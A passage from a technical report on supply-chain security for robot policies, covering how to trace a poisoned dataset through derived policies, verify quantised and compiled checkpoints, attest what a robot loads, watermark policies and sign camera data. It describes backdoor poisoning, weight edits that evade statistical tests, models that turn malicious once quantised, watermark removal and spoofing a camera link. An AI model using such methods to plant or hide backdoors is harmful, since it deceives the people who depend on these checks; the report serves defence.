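| 5 | customer | policy A, 50 episodes of its own | policy C |
| 6 | hobbyist | dataset 14 | Hobby-10 |
| 7 | hobbyist | base weights, dataset 7 | policy D |

The investigator starts with dataset 14 and looks for every record that lists it as an input. She adds the outputs to her list and repeats the search with those:

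1. Dataset 14 is an input in records 1 and 6, which adds Lab-500 and Hobby-10.
2. Lab-500 is an input in records 2 and 3, which adds policy A and Uni-1500. Nobody has recorded any use of Hobby-10.
3. Policy A is an input in record 5 and Uni-1500 in record 4, which adds policies C and B.
4. No record lists policy B or C as an input, so the search ends.

She has found three derived datasets and three policies. Policy D isn't on the list, and its owner can carry on using it.

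The list shows what the poison may have affected. The hobbyist made Hobby-10 from ten of the 25 episodes in dataset 14, and those ten may all be clean. She could check this if the records contained a hash for each episode. The poison made up 1% of the training episodes for policy A but only a third of 1% for policy B, and the customer trained policy C further on clean data. The smaller share and the further training might each have weakened the backdoor or left it intact. The odd word is in the instructions of the 5 episodes, so all three owners now know what to test for.

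The records also help with the repair. The laboratory can remove dataset 14, merge the other 475 episodes, and retrain with the same code, base weights and settings. The university and the customer can then do the same with the new files.

### Where the search breaks

Each record lists its own inputs, so the owner of policy B can trace it back to dataset 14 using records 4, 3 and 1. An investigator who wants to trace forward from dataset 14 has to find records published by people she has never heard of, so she needs a collection of everybody's records that she can search by input. A public log like the one in Atlas could provide this, but it would cover only the records people submit to it.

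If the university never published record 3, her search misses both Uni-1500 and policy B. Record 4 is still valid, but nothing connects it to the laboratory. The university's users are slightly better off, because when they trace policy B backwards they reach a dataset of unknown origin and can treat that as a warning. A hub could encourage this by marking policies whose records don't reach back to the original uploads.

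A false record does more harm than a missing one because it leaves no visible gap. Suppose the customer hides that it built on policy A by signing a version of record 5 that lists the base weights instead. Policy C no longer appears in the search, and anyone who traces it backwards finds a history that looks complete and innocent. The signature will help hold the customer responsible if the truth comes out, but it won't help the investigator find policy C before then.

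Anyone can also sign a record about somebody else's files. A competitor could falsely claim that policy D came from dataset 14 and get the policy withdrawn. The investigator should give most weight to records signed by whoever published the policy, and treat accusations from others as leads to follow up.

The chain also breaks when somebody changes a file without recording the change. If the hobbyist had re-encoded the video in dataset 14 and uploaded it under a new name, neither the video hashes nor a Datasig fingerprint would reveal the connection. The investigator would have to compare the joint readings or the pictures, which takes more work but may succeed, because few people bother to disguise them.

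Training in a TEE would have made the customer's lie much harder, because the approved program would have recorded policy A as an input. It would not have prevented the university's missing record, because hardware can't make people publish what they did. The most practical remedy is probably to have LeRobot's merge, conversion and training commands write and upload these records by default. Well-meaning users would then publish records automatically, and they are likely to hold most of the affected copies in a recall.

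## From the signed checkpoint to the policy a robot runs

When a laboratory recalls a policy, a robot's owner needs to know whether her robot runs it. She may not be able to find out by comparing hashes, because the file on the robot is often not the one the laboratory signed. Engineers change the weights in several ways before a robot uses them, and each change produces a file that the original signature doesn't cover.

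Fine-tuning is the most obvious case. Sometimes the trainer leaves the original weights alone and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights. For a table of weights $W$ with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, a typical adapter consists of two narrow tables, $B$ and $A$, and the policy computes with

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers instead of 4.2 million. While the adapter stays in its own file, the signature on $W$ remains valid, and the trainer can sign the adapter separately. People often merge the adapter into $W$ to save computing time on the robot, but the merged $W'$ matches neither signature.

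Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, which saves memory and time. In a simple 4-bit format, each weight becomes one of 16 codes, and a block of neighbouring weights shares a scale. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.093 becomes code 5, which the robot reads back as 0.1. Compilation then turns the network into a program for one type of processor.

### Preparing an open VLA for an onboard computer

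GR00T N1.7 is an open VLA for humanoid robots, with 3 billion weights, from NVIDIA. A tutorial, Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, shows how to run a fine-tuned version on the Jetson AGX Thor, NVIDIA's onboard computer for robots. The steps produce these files:

| Step | What it does | New files |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Fetches ten checkpoint files | none |
| Statistics | Computes normalisation statistics from a robot dataset | `meta/stats.json` |
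| Export | Writes each part of the network in ONNX, an exchange format, and computes some values in advance | ONNX files, `action_head_constants.pt` |
| Calibrate | Uses 10 samples of robot data to set the number ranges for 8-bit and 4-bit storage | quantised ONNX files |
| Build | Compiles the network with NVIDIA's TensorRT | eight `.engine` files |

A signature on the checkpoint covers only the first row. The robot uses both old and new files because a few light operations still run from the original checkpoint.

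The conversion also brings in material from other people. GR00T's language and vision backbone is a separate download, and the calibration data comes from a community account. The tutorial pins NVIDIA's code to one commit, but it fetches a patch of about 2,700 new lines from a web address without giving a hash to check it against. People who recorded their own data with LeRobot may have to convert it too. According to Seeed Studio's *Fine-tune GR00T N1.7 for reBot Arm and Deploy on Jetson Thor*, GR00T accepts only version 2.1 of the dataset format, while LeRobot now records in version 3.

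Engineers go through these steps to make the policy run faster. On the Thor, the original GR00T takes about 126 milliseconds per prediction and the compiled one about 40, so the robot can react about three times as often. Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* reports a similar speedup, from 132 to 49 milliseconds, for a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. That model's weights go through two format conversions before compilation.

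The laboratory can't solve the problem by signing one compiled copy for all its customers. NVIDIA's *Exporting to ONNX / TensorRT* warns that an engine built on one type of graphics processor may run badly, or not at all, on another. If the customers use three types of onboard computer, the laboratory has to build and sign three sets of engines or let the customers build their own.

Both tutorials show how to compare the compiled policy with the original on the same inputs. The main measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. It is 0.9997 for GR00T and about 0.995 for π₀.₅. On five recorded trajectories, GR00T's average error against the recorded actions rose from 0.0131 to 0.0158, although Jetson AI Lab reports no measurable loss in task success.

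This is a sensible test for conversion mistakes but a poor one for tampering. An engine that doubled every command would still have a cosine similarity of 1. The GR00T script also reports the average difference, which would reveal the doubling, but neither test would detect a backdoor.

### Repeating the conversion

A stricter test is to repeat the conversion and compare hashes, as programmers do with reproducible software. Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether outsiders can do this with quantised language models in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. Their sample was the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, a format for running language models on ordinary computers, minus two that contained no weights.

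For each of the other 198, they looked for four things:

- the full-precision weights;
- the version of the quantisation program;
- the calibration file, if the publisher had used one;
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind that program.

No repository supplied all four, partly because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment. Publishers could have described the environment in their model cards, but only 19 cards gave the program's version, and none named the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic setting that turned out to matter. 148 repositories lacked only the record of version and environment.

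The files may be reproducible despite the score of 0 out of 198. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce two quantised files from each of four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight files. They then supplied two missing settings.

One was the recipe, which gives the precision of each part of the network. A card may name a standard 4-bit preset even though the publisher stored some parts more precisely. The other was floating-point contraction, which determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes $1.23 \times 1.11 - 1.36$. If it rounds the product, 1.3653, to 1.37 before subtracting, it gets 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.00530. Such differences can change the scale the program chooses for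 a block of weights, and therefore the codes it stores.

With both settings, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files on x86 processors, the usual type in desktop computers, and five on arm64 processors, the type in the Jetson. The file that failed on both came from an older version of the program, which adapted itself to the publisher's exact processor. The other two failures on arm64 came from blocks of zeros that the processors encoded differently, with no effect on the weights' values. Switching contraction off made one model 0.06% worse at predicting text, which is within the measurement error.

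Liu and Tsai recomputed the calibration file from the same weights and text, but none of its 186 entries matched the published values exactly. Quantising with the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tables of weights. Publishers therefore have to release the calibration file itself and sign its hash.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a list of all these inputs. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the conversion and publish their results in a transparency log, so that ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat it.

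### What a rebuild can't catch

An exact match shows that somebody converted the stated inputs honestly, but the inputs may be bad. Researchers have made language models that behave well at full precision and maliciously once quantised. Anyone who repeats the quantisation gets the same malicious file, and the hashes match. The hashes also match if everyone uses the same calibration file and an attacker chose that file to cause harm.

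If honest rebuilds differ slightly, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide malicious changes among them. Liu and Tsai estimate that about 2 million small changes, spread evenly across a model with 1.5 billion weights, could pass as ordinary variation. An attacker who chooses the changes well needs fewer. They made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly editing the weights for a single word, and none of their statistical tests detected the edits. The attack worked on two of three prompts.

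Rebuilding only a random sample doesn't help much either. If an attacker alters $m$ of $N$ blocks and a verifier rebuilds $k$ of them, her chance of finding an altered block is about

$$1 - e^{-km/N}.$$

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 are altered, a checker has to rebuild about 810,000 randomly chosen blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

Liu and Tsai tested quantisation on ordinary processors and left out graphics processors, which the GR00T tools use. They also didn't study robot policies, so their figures don't measure how many of those an outsider could rebuild. The underlying problem is the same, though. A customer can't tell from a signature on GR00T's checkpoint which engine files are correct. To make a rebuild possible, the laboratory would have to record at least the checkpoint's hash, the precision of each part, the 10 calibration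 samples, the versions of the conversion tools and the type of graphics processor.

Even that may not produce identical engines, because TensorRT usually picks among alternative routines by timing them on the device. For conversions that nobody can repeat exactly, Liu and Tsai suggest attestation by a TEE, as in attested training. Until somebody builds this for robots, the laboratory's best option is probably to compile the engines itself, sign them, and name the original checkpoint in a signed record. Customers, who already trust the laboratory's training, would also have to trust its conversion.

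### Checking when the robot starts

Signing an engine helps only if something checks the signature. Neither Jetson tutorial includes this check, so the robot's owner would have to add it to the software that loads the policy.

A program has to verify a policy before loading it, because loading can run an attacker's code. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* describes such a flaw in Transformers, a library that π₀.₅ uses. An attacker could put instructions in a model's configuration file that made the library run the attacker's code while loading the model, even with the recommended safety setting switched on. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0.

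An attacker can also swap a file after the software checks it but before the software loads it. If the software checks an engine file at 9:00:00 and opens it again at 9:00:05 to load it, anyone who can write to the disk has five seconds to replace it. The software can prevent this by reading the file once, hashing the copy in memory and running that same copy. Alternatively, the owner can keep the policy on a read-only part of the disk and have the operating system check each block against a hash tree when reading it. Neither method protects the policy after loading, and a robot may run for weeks without a restart.

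An intruder could also replace the checking program with one that always reports success. Secure boot makes this harder by having each stage of the start-up check the next:

1. The processor holds a small program and the hash of a public key in memory that nobody can rewrite.
2. This program checks the signature on the boot loader and runs it only if the signature is valid.
3. The boot loader does the same for the operating system.

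On many computers the chain stops there, and the policy is treated as an ordinary data file. To extend the chain to the policy, the owner has to make the operating system reject any checking program or policy that lacks a valid signature.

Secure boot protects a robot but doesn't show anyone else what software the robot loaded. To check that, the owner needs remote attestation, in which a device sends a distant verifier a signed report of its software. A security chip sets $R$ to a fixed value at startup. Before each boot stage starts the next, it hashes the next stage's file to get $h$, and the chip replaces $R$ with $H(R \| h)$. The policy can be the last file hashed. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with $R$, so the robot can't reuse an old report. The verifier then compares $R$ with the expected value.

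In a recall, a company with 500 robots could use this to check what each one had loaded and find those with policy A, provided the company knew the hashes of the policy's compiled copies.

The attestation report covers only what the robot loaded. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two separate ways to take full control of a humanoid's computer, one of them starting over Bluetooth. In August 2026 it was unclear which firmware versions fixed the flaws. An intruder with that much control could alter the policy in memory, or bypass it and send commands to the motors. The intruder couldn't forge the chip's signature without its key, but wouldn't need to, because $R$ would still have the value from the clean start.

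### A verified policy on an unprotected server

The LeRobot flaw mentioned earlier, CVE-2026-25874, shows how little protection verifying a file may give. According to VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the official record of the flaw, both the policy server and the robot's software unpacked incoming messages with pickle. Neither checked who had sent the messages, and the connection was not encrypted. VulnCheck rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

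Suppose the laboratory's customer checks the policy's signature and then starts such a server. An attacker who takes over the server can control the arm without changing any of the policy's files, so the check would still succeed if the customer repeated it.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that a researcher known as chenpinji told the LeRobot team about the problem in December 2025. The team acknowledged it in January and said this part of the code needed to be almost completely rewritten. Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck found the flaw independently and published details in April, while it was still unpatched. The project's technical lead, Steven Palma, said LeRobot had mainly been a research tool, so "deployment security hasn't been a strong focus until now". Lobstein noted the irony that Hugging Face had created the safetensors format for weights because pickle is dangerous.

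It is unclear which release fixes the flaw. In early June, Tech Times reported that the developers had added a fix to the public code but not yet to a stable release. Version 0.6.0 followed in July. VulnCheck's record, last updated on 23 June, lists no fixed version and gives the status of releases after 0.5.1 as unknown. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), a copy in a public database of software flaws, was updated on 16 July but still lists the affected versions as "through 0.5.1". It is safest to treat 0.5.1 and earlier as vulnerable, and to confirm that a newer version contains the fix before opening the server to a network.

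Even without pickle, an attacker can send false camera images to a server that accepts messages from anyone, and false actions to a robot that doesn't check where they come from. The server and the robot each need to prove who they are, for instance with certificates. The π₀.₅ tutorial also sets up a policy server that listens on all of the computer's network addresses, and its example client supplies an address and a port but no password. On a shared network, the owner should add a firewall or a login.

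### Recognising a policy by its movements

An owner who suspects that a competitor's robots run her stolen policy can't check a signature, because she can't access their files. But she may be able to film the robots and look for a watermark, a hidden pattern in the policy's actions that she can detect with a secret key. Unlike a signature, a good watermark survives quantisation and other small changes.

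Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, designed a watermark called CoNoCo for policies that add some randomness to their actions. At step $k$, such a policy outputs

$$a_k = \mu_k + \Sigma_k \epsilon_k,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the intended action, $\epsilon_k$ is random noise and $\Sigma_k$ sets its size. CoNoCo computes the noise from a secret key and concentrates it in a secret band of frequencies. At any single step, the noise has the same probability distribution as before. To detect the watermark, the owner computes the noise again from the key, measures the robot's speed from outside, and calculates how closely the two vary together within the band, on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot's weight and friction distort its movements, but in the idealised case they don't affect this score.

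If the watermark is as strong within the band as everything else combined, the expected score is $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71. Amir and colleagues tested CoNoCo on a real wheeled robot that drove to random points while a motion-capture system recorded it. They made 40 recordings with the watermark and 40 without, each 50 seconds long. CoNoCo was among the best of the four methods they compared, and the robot performed its task as well with the watermark as without it. In simulations, detection was nearly perfect, even from video.

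They report these results as the trade-off between detections and false alarms, not as a detection rate at one fixed false-alarm rate. Forty unmarked runs are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate, because even if none had caused a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 7%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, hide the pattern earlier in the process. Many VLAs start from a list of random numbers, $z$, and turn it into a short series of actions. For a few of these series in each run, the owner mixes in numbers $r$ computed from her key:

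$$z' = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,z + \beta r.$$

The result has the same distribution as ordinary noise, and the network spreads the pattern across the whole movement. To detect the pattern, the owner records the robot's commands and searches for the starting numbers that best explain them. She compares those with the numbers from her key and from 32 decoy keys. Unlike CoNoCo, this method needs the commands themselves, so a video isn't enough.

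Liu and colleagues tested π₀.₅ and a second model, LingBot-VA, on two sets of simulated tasks. With 16 runs per decision and a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, they detected the watermark every time in all four combinations. Task success changed by −4 to +7 percentage points. But for LingBot-VA on one set of tasks, the actual false-alarm rate was 2.4%. A positive result therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove theft. If an owner tested 1,000 policies and five were stolen, she would accuse about 10 innocent users at a 1% false-alarm rate and about 24 at 2.4%.

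The watermark survived most changes to the weights. The detection rate was 100% in every combination after adapter training and at least 94% after 8-bit quantisation, but removing 30% of the weights reduced it to 56% in one case. Altering the actions of π₀.₅ was more effective at defeating detection on one set of tasks. Strong smoothing or added jitter cut the detection rate to below 20%, even with 64 runs, while the robot still succeeded about 95% of the time.

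The two teams disagree about how well a watermark in a narrow band of frequencies can withstand filtering. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker can find the band and filter it out. In their test on π₀.₅, filtering reduced single-run detection from 82% to 17% and changed the actions only modestly, but the watermark was a simple wave pattern of their own, not CoNoCo. Amir and colleagues had already argued that filtering also removes useful movement, but they demonstrated this with an artificial signal that had 60% of its content in the band. The effect of filtering probably depends on how much the robot's task uses those frequencies.

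Neither method would protect a checkpoint on a public hub. The watermark pattern is in the random numbers rather than the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run them with ordinary random numbers, which carry no watermark. Liu and colleagues assume that the owner offers the policy as an online service or in a sealed package. Even then, a thief can train a new policy on the old one's actions, and Liu and colleagues' pattern doesn't carry over to the new policy.

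Amir and colleagues also suggest that regulators could use watermarks to check remotely whether a vehicle runs an approved policy. This seems risky, because a watermark that survives fine-tuning could also survive fine-tuning on poisoned data. The regulator would then recognise the approved policy and miss the added backdoor.

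## Cameras that sign what they capture

A contributor can hash and sign 25 episodes fabricated with a script as easily as 25 real ones. Hashes, signatures and training records all start from a finished file, so they can't be used to detect pictures that no camera took. Capture attestation starts earlier, with a signature made in or next to a sensor to certify that the data came from that sensor. It gives the recipient evidence of where a recording came from as well as what happened to the file later.

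Engineers developed cameras that sign their images mainly for news photography and, more recently, for cars. Nobody appears to have published a robot dataset signed by the cameras that recorded it.

### The C2PA record and later edits

The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Leica, Sony, Nikon, Canon and Google's Pixel 10 already use it, according to PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27*. A C2PA manifest is a signed record that describes a single picture or video, not a folder of files. It contains statements about how the file was made, a hash that ties the statements to that file, and a signature with a certificate for the signer's key.

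Suppose Ana photographs a black cube on her workbench, then crops and brightens the picture. Editing changes the bytes, so the hash in the camera's manifest no longer matches. A C2PA editing program therefore adds a second manifest and keeps the first one (the hashes are invented):

| | Camera's manifest | Editing program's manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the picture | 3b7c… | d952… |
| Statements | taken with this camera at 14:07 | cropped, brightened |
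| Earlier record | none | hash of the camera's manifest |
| Signer's key belongs to | camera | editing program |

A recipient can check d952… against the picture she has, but she can't check 3b7c…, which belongs to the uncropped picture, so she has to rely on the editing program's list of changes. If somebody tampered with the program so that it also painted out a cable next to the cube and left this off the list, both signatures would still be valid.

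For robot data, a manifest that records edits could be more useful than a plain hash. LeRobot's re-encoding command could add a manifest stating that it had re-encoded a signed original, so a recipient would know why the hash had changed. The recipient would still have to trust the command or ask for the original video. Anyone can also delete a manifest, and a missing one is little evidence of tampering, because most authentic pictures have none.

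### Three places to make the signature

Pictures are easiest to sign in ordinary software. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025), a proposal for securing cameras, points out that such software can attest only that it received certain pixels, not that they came from a camera. LeRobot's recording program could sign each episode as it saves it, but LeRobot is open source, so a contributor could modify their copy to sign invented episodes.

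A camera or phone can instead keep the key in a protected part of its main processor, where ordinary programs can't read it. The weak point is then the link between the sensor and the processor. Most devices use a standard connection called MIPI CSI-2, which in its usual form neither encrypts the pixel data nor checks who sent it. Jang describes how an attacker could exploit this:

1. The attacker generates a fake video on a computer.
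2. He connects the computer's HDMI output, normally meant for a monitor, to an adapter that converts it into a camera signal. Shops sell such adapters openly.
3. He plugs the adapter into the device in place of its sensor.
4. The device processes the video as its own camera's output and signs it.

Contributors who record with a USB webcam don't need the adapter, because free programs can present a video file to the computer as a webcam.

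To protect the link, Jang's design, also called Signing Right Away, first has the sensor and processor prove their identities to each other, which excludes the adapter. The sensor then encrypts the picture data and adds a message authentication code (MAC), a check value computed with a secret that only the two chips share. It also numbers the frames so that an attacker can't replay an old one. The processor does all further steps in a TEE and signs a C2PA manifest for the finished picture.

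The MIPI Alliance, which maintains the connection standard, has published a similar framework for protecting the link, mainly for driver assistance and self-driving cars. It has a lighter profile that only detects changes and another that can also encrypt the pictures. A robot maker could probably adopt it more easily than a system designed for news photographers, because a robot's computer, like a car's, has to verify that its pictures come from its own cameras. But the framework protects only the device itself. The processor holds the shared secret and could compute a valid MAC for any picture, so a laboratory that receives the recording later can't use the MAC as proof that the pictures came from the camera. Jang adds the signed manifest for that reason.

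The third option is to sign inside the sensor, before the data reaches the link. This stops the adapter attack without a shared secret, and an intruder who controls the operating system can't change the pixels without invalidating the signature. But software processes the raw data before people view it, which changes the bytes, so the sensor's signature doesn't cover the finished picture. Each point on a typical sensor measures only red, green or blue light, and software estimates the other two colours from neighbouring points, a step called demosaicing. It then corrects the lens's flaws, adjusts the brightness and compresses the result.

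| What the attacker does | Ordinary software signs | Processor signs | Sensor signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the file before signing | works | fails | fails |
| Sends false pictures over the link | works | works, unless the link has protection | fails |
| Takes over the operating system | works | works, unless a TEE does the processing and signing | fails for the raw data |
| Points the camera at a screen | works | works | works |

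### How a Nikon camera came to sign other people's pictures

A camera can sign a picture it did not take, even if its signing key is secure. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III in August 2025. Within weeks, a photographer found a way to make it sign another camera's picture using multiple-exposure mode, which blends several pictures into one. The camera accepted an existing file from the memory card as the first picture. If the second exposure was black, the blend looked like the first picture, and the Z6III signed it. In September, Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

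The signatures on these pictures were valid, and nobody had stolen a key. Nikon seems right to have revoked the certificates, since nobody could tell from a signature which pictures had come in through the memory card. But the revocation also meant that pictures honest photographers had taken with the same camera model no longer had a trusted signature.

Jang recalls that the security company ElcomSoft extracted private keys from the firmware of earlier Canon and Nikon signing cameras. Anyone with such a key can sign any picture on an ordinary computer. Keeping the key in a TEE, as Jang proposes, would make extraction much harder, but it wouldn't have helped with the Z6III, which made the unwanted signatures itself. The signing step also has to refuse any picture that didn't come directly from the sensor. A signing version of LeRobot would need the same rule.

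### Apple Reference Image

In September 2026, Apple announced Apple Reference Image with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which went on sale on 18 September (Apple, 2026). The feature signs pictures in the sensor and also deals with the processing that follows. Apple's security engineers then explained the design in a longer article dated 15 September (Apple, 2026). *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) describes the keys and signatures more mathematically.

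Two steps take place at the factory:

1. The sensor generates a key pair. According to Apple, the private key never leaves the sensor. Apple certifies the public key.
2. The phone's security processor, the Secure Enclave, has its own key. Apple signs a record that pairs this security processor with this sensor.

When the user takes a picture in Reference mode, the phone makes two signatures:

3. The sensor has started in a special mode that stops its own firmware from changing pixels. It signs the raw pixels $R$ together with $h$, a hash of the time and pairing information: $\sigma_S = \text{Sign}_S(R \,\|\, h)$.
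4. A few details, such as the focal length and digital zoom, come from outside the sensor. The Secure Enclave signs these details, $M$, together with a hash of the sensor's signature: $\sigma_E = \text{Sign}_E(H(\sigma_S) \,\|\, M)$. Nobody can then attach the details of one picture to another.

The phone saves all this as a raw file, which Apple calls a secure digital negative. The user can keep it or share it with someone else to develop later. Developing it requires Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple's protected cloud service:

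5. The phone uploads the whole negative. PCC checks both signatures, the times, and whether the sensor and security processor belong together. This last check should stop someone from removing a genuine sensor and using it in another device to pass off fake photos.
6. A neural network scores how closely the raw data resembles the output of a real iPhone sensor.
7. PCC turns the raw data into an ordinary JPEG picture.
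8. It hashes the JPEG and checks whether Apple has revoked the picture or the sensor. Apple's signing service then signs the result, using a method that is also meant to withstand future quantum computers.

According to Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works*, the reference image should look duller than the phone's normal photo because PCC does only basic processing. A viewer can compare the two to look for edits.

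Viewers see Apple's final signature but not the sensor's, so they can't check steps 3 to 7 themselves and have to trust that Apple's cloud checked them. Apple withholds the sensor's signature for privacy, because anyone who could see the sensor's key could work out which pictures came from the same phone. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple's aim of avoiding "even implicit public association" between such photos.

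Apple supports that trust with remote attestation. Faq-mac's *Entender la nueva "Imagen de referencia" de Apple* (2026), a Spanish translation of Apple's article, explains that Apple records every version of the cloud software in a transparency log and publishes the compiled programs. The phone uploads data only to a server that can attest to running a logged version. Outside experts can inspect the programs, but Husain and Nguyen note two obstacles. Researchers who examined PCC couldn't rebuild its programs from the published source code, and Apple can delay the release of some programs by up to 90 days. (Their own experiment concerns what an approved cloud program might do with the pictures it receives.)

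#### When the camera took the picture

A phone's clock is easy to change, so Apple uses signed time tokens to set limits on when a picture could have been taken. The phone requests a token from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the most recent one. The sensor's signature covers a hash of the time information, which includes that token, so the picture can't be older than the token. After the capture, the phone requests a second token, which sets the latest possible time.

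If the phone gets a token at 14:00, takes a picture at 14:07 and gets the next token at 14:08, Apple guarantees that the camera took the picture between 14:00 and 14:08. If the phone is offline from Friday at 18:00 until Monday at 9:00, Apple can only place a picture taken on Saturday within that 63-hour period.

If the first token fails its check, Apple uses 31 March 2026 as the earliest time, because the feature didn't exist before then. If the second is missing or invalid, Apple uses the time of development as the latest time. A user who leaves a picture undeveloped for a year could then get an accurate time range of more than a year, which would be too wide to be much use.

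#### Withdrawing a picture

Apple can revoke a single picture or all pictures from one sensor, which is much more precise than revoking every Z6III certificate. Apple can therefore withdraw a false signature, which Sigstore's signers cannot do. For this purpose, Apple keeps a private record linking pictures to sensors, though Engadget reports that the service holding the record cannot access the pictures.

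Apple also keeps a running score for each sensor, based on the neural network's results. If somebody extracted a sensor's key and used it to sign computer-generated data, a series of poor scores could reveal the fraud. The method could miss good fakes or penalise an honest user with a damaged sensor. Apple's main description of the system doesn't include error rates.

As with revoked certificates, if Apple withdraws a picture's signature after someone has saved both, the saved file won't show the withdrawal.

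#### Which devices, which countries, and no video

Only the main camera of the two new phones can take reference images, according to Apple's *iPhone 18 Pro Technical Specifications*. Older iPhones lack the necessary sensor. Users have to turn the feature on first. According to Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026), the feature wasn't available in China at launch because of regulatory requirements, and iPhone 18 Pro users in the EU can't take reference images. People with iOS 27, iPadOS 27 or macOS 27 can still develop and view them.

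Apple describes the feature only for photos, whereas robot policies learn from video. Fifty one-minute episodes contain 90,000 frames, and developing each frame separately in Apple's cloud would be impractical.

The difficulty with signing every frame is the size of the raw frames. At 1920 by 1080 and 12 bits per pixel, each takes up about 3.1 megabytes, so the 50 episodes would take up 280 gigabytes. The signatures would add less than 6 megabytes per camera, since sensors like Apple's produce signatures of about 64 bytes. If the contributor compresses the video and throws the raw frames away, nobody can check the sensor's signatures. Someone building a signing camera for robots would have to store all the raw frames or have a trusted program compress the video and sign the result, much as Apple does with photos.

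### Apple's case against C2PA, and the replies

Apple makes two main objections to C2PA. First, it says C2PA systems attach their records after capture, which leaves them "vulnerable to compromise at any point in the editing chain" in ways viewers can't detect. Second, it says the records can tie a picture to a particular device or person, which could endanger photographers in dangerous places. Apple also faults earlier systems for taking timestamps from the device's operating system.

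The painted-out cable shows that Apple is right that viewers must trust each editing program. But Apple's point about capture applies to how manufacturers have used C2PA, not to the format. A C2PA record can contain a statement from protected hardware, as it does in Jang's design, where the operating system never has access to the picture before it is signed. A manufacturer could presumably also put a sensor's signature in the record.

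Apple's approach also doesn't record edits. It gives the viewer an unedited picture to compare with the edited one. This works well for a single photograph on a newspaper's front page, where the viewer can quickly see whether a person has been removed. It wouldn't work for a merged and re-encoded dataset of 500 episodes, where the recipient needs software to follow the changes. Apple's approach could be combined with C2PA, using a reference image as the starting point and a C2PA record of everything that happened afterwards.

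The most serious objection to Apple's system is how much of it Apple controls. Apple makes the phone, certifies the sensor's key, supplies the time tokens, develops the picture, signs it and decides what to revoke. If Apple closed the cloud service, users could no longer turn their negatives into reference images. If a government forced it to revoke an embarrassing picture, outsiders might find it hard to tell this from an ordinary revocation. Photographers' anonymity also depends on Apple's cloud, and developers on Hacker News and Reddit objected to this, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

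Other manufacturers may never adopt Apple's system. PhotoWorkout warned before the launch that Apple could end up with a system incompatible with anyone else's, and Tom's Guide, in *iPhone 18 Pro's Reference Image mode*, doubts that Android phone makers will adopt Apple's.

Husain and Nguyen discuss several ways to depend less on one company. The phone could develop the picture itself, but the whole process would have to stay trustworthy even if an attacker took over the operating system. Apple could publish an exact, repeatable method so anyone could develop the negative and compare the result, although corrections for particular hardware would be hard to standardise. Several independent organisations could also develop the same picture and compare their results, but more parties would then see it. Of these, the repeatable method looks best for robot datasets, because laboratories already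 share the data and could check one another's work.

A laboratory that collects episodes from 20 strangers can't expect them all to own the same phone. With C2PA it could accept cameras from many manufacturers, but it would depend on the security of the least secure camera. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a list of accepted models and remove any that fails as the Z6III did. The laboratory would also need to record which model filmed each episode so that it could find the affected episodes afterwards.

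### Photographing a screen

All these systems will sign a picture of a picture. If a contributor points a signing camera at a good monitor playing a computer-generated video of an arm lifting a cube, the sensor records real light and the camera produces a valid signature. InfoQ reports that developers also raised this objection to Apple's system. The signature shows only that the sensor recorded that light and, with Apple's time tokens, that it did so within the stated period, even if the arm and cube never existed. The date can also mislead, since a photograph taken today of a ten-year-old picture gets today's date.

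Apple's neural network probably won't help much in detecting photographs of screens, because it checks for signs that the data came from an iPhone sensor, and a photograph of a screen taken with an iPhone does come from one.

A script can write 500 false episodes in minutes, while forging them by filming a screen takes more than eight hours if each video lasts one minute. That delay would discourage a casual prankster, but a determined attacker can leave the equipment running overnight.

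Additional signals can make the trick harder. One is depth. If two cameras sit side by side, a nearby object appears at different positions in their two pictures. The shift in pixels is

$$d = \frac{fB}{Z},$$

where $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $Z$ the distance to the object. With $f = 3{,}000$ and $B = 2$ cm, a cube 50 cm away shifts by 120 pixels and a wall 1 m away by 60. If both are only pictures on a flat screen 50 cm away, they shift by 120 pixels each. A program can detect this easily, provided that both cameras sign their pictures and do so at the same moment. Apple's reference images come from one camera, so they don't support this check.

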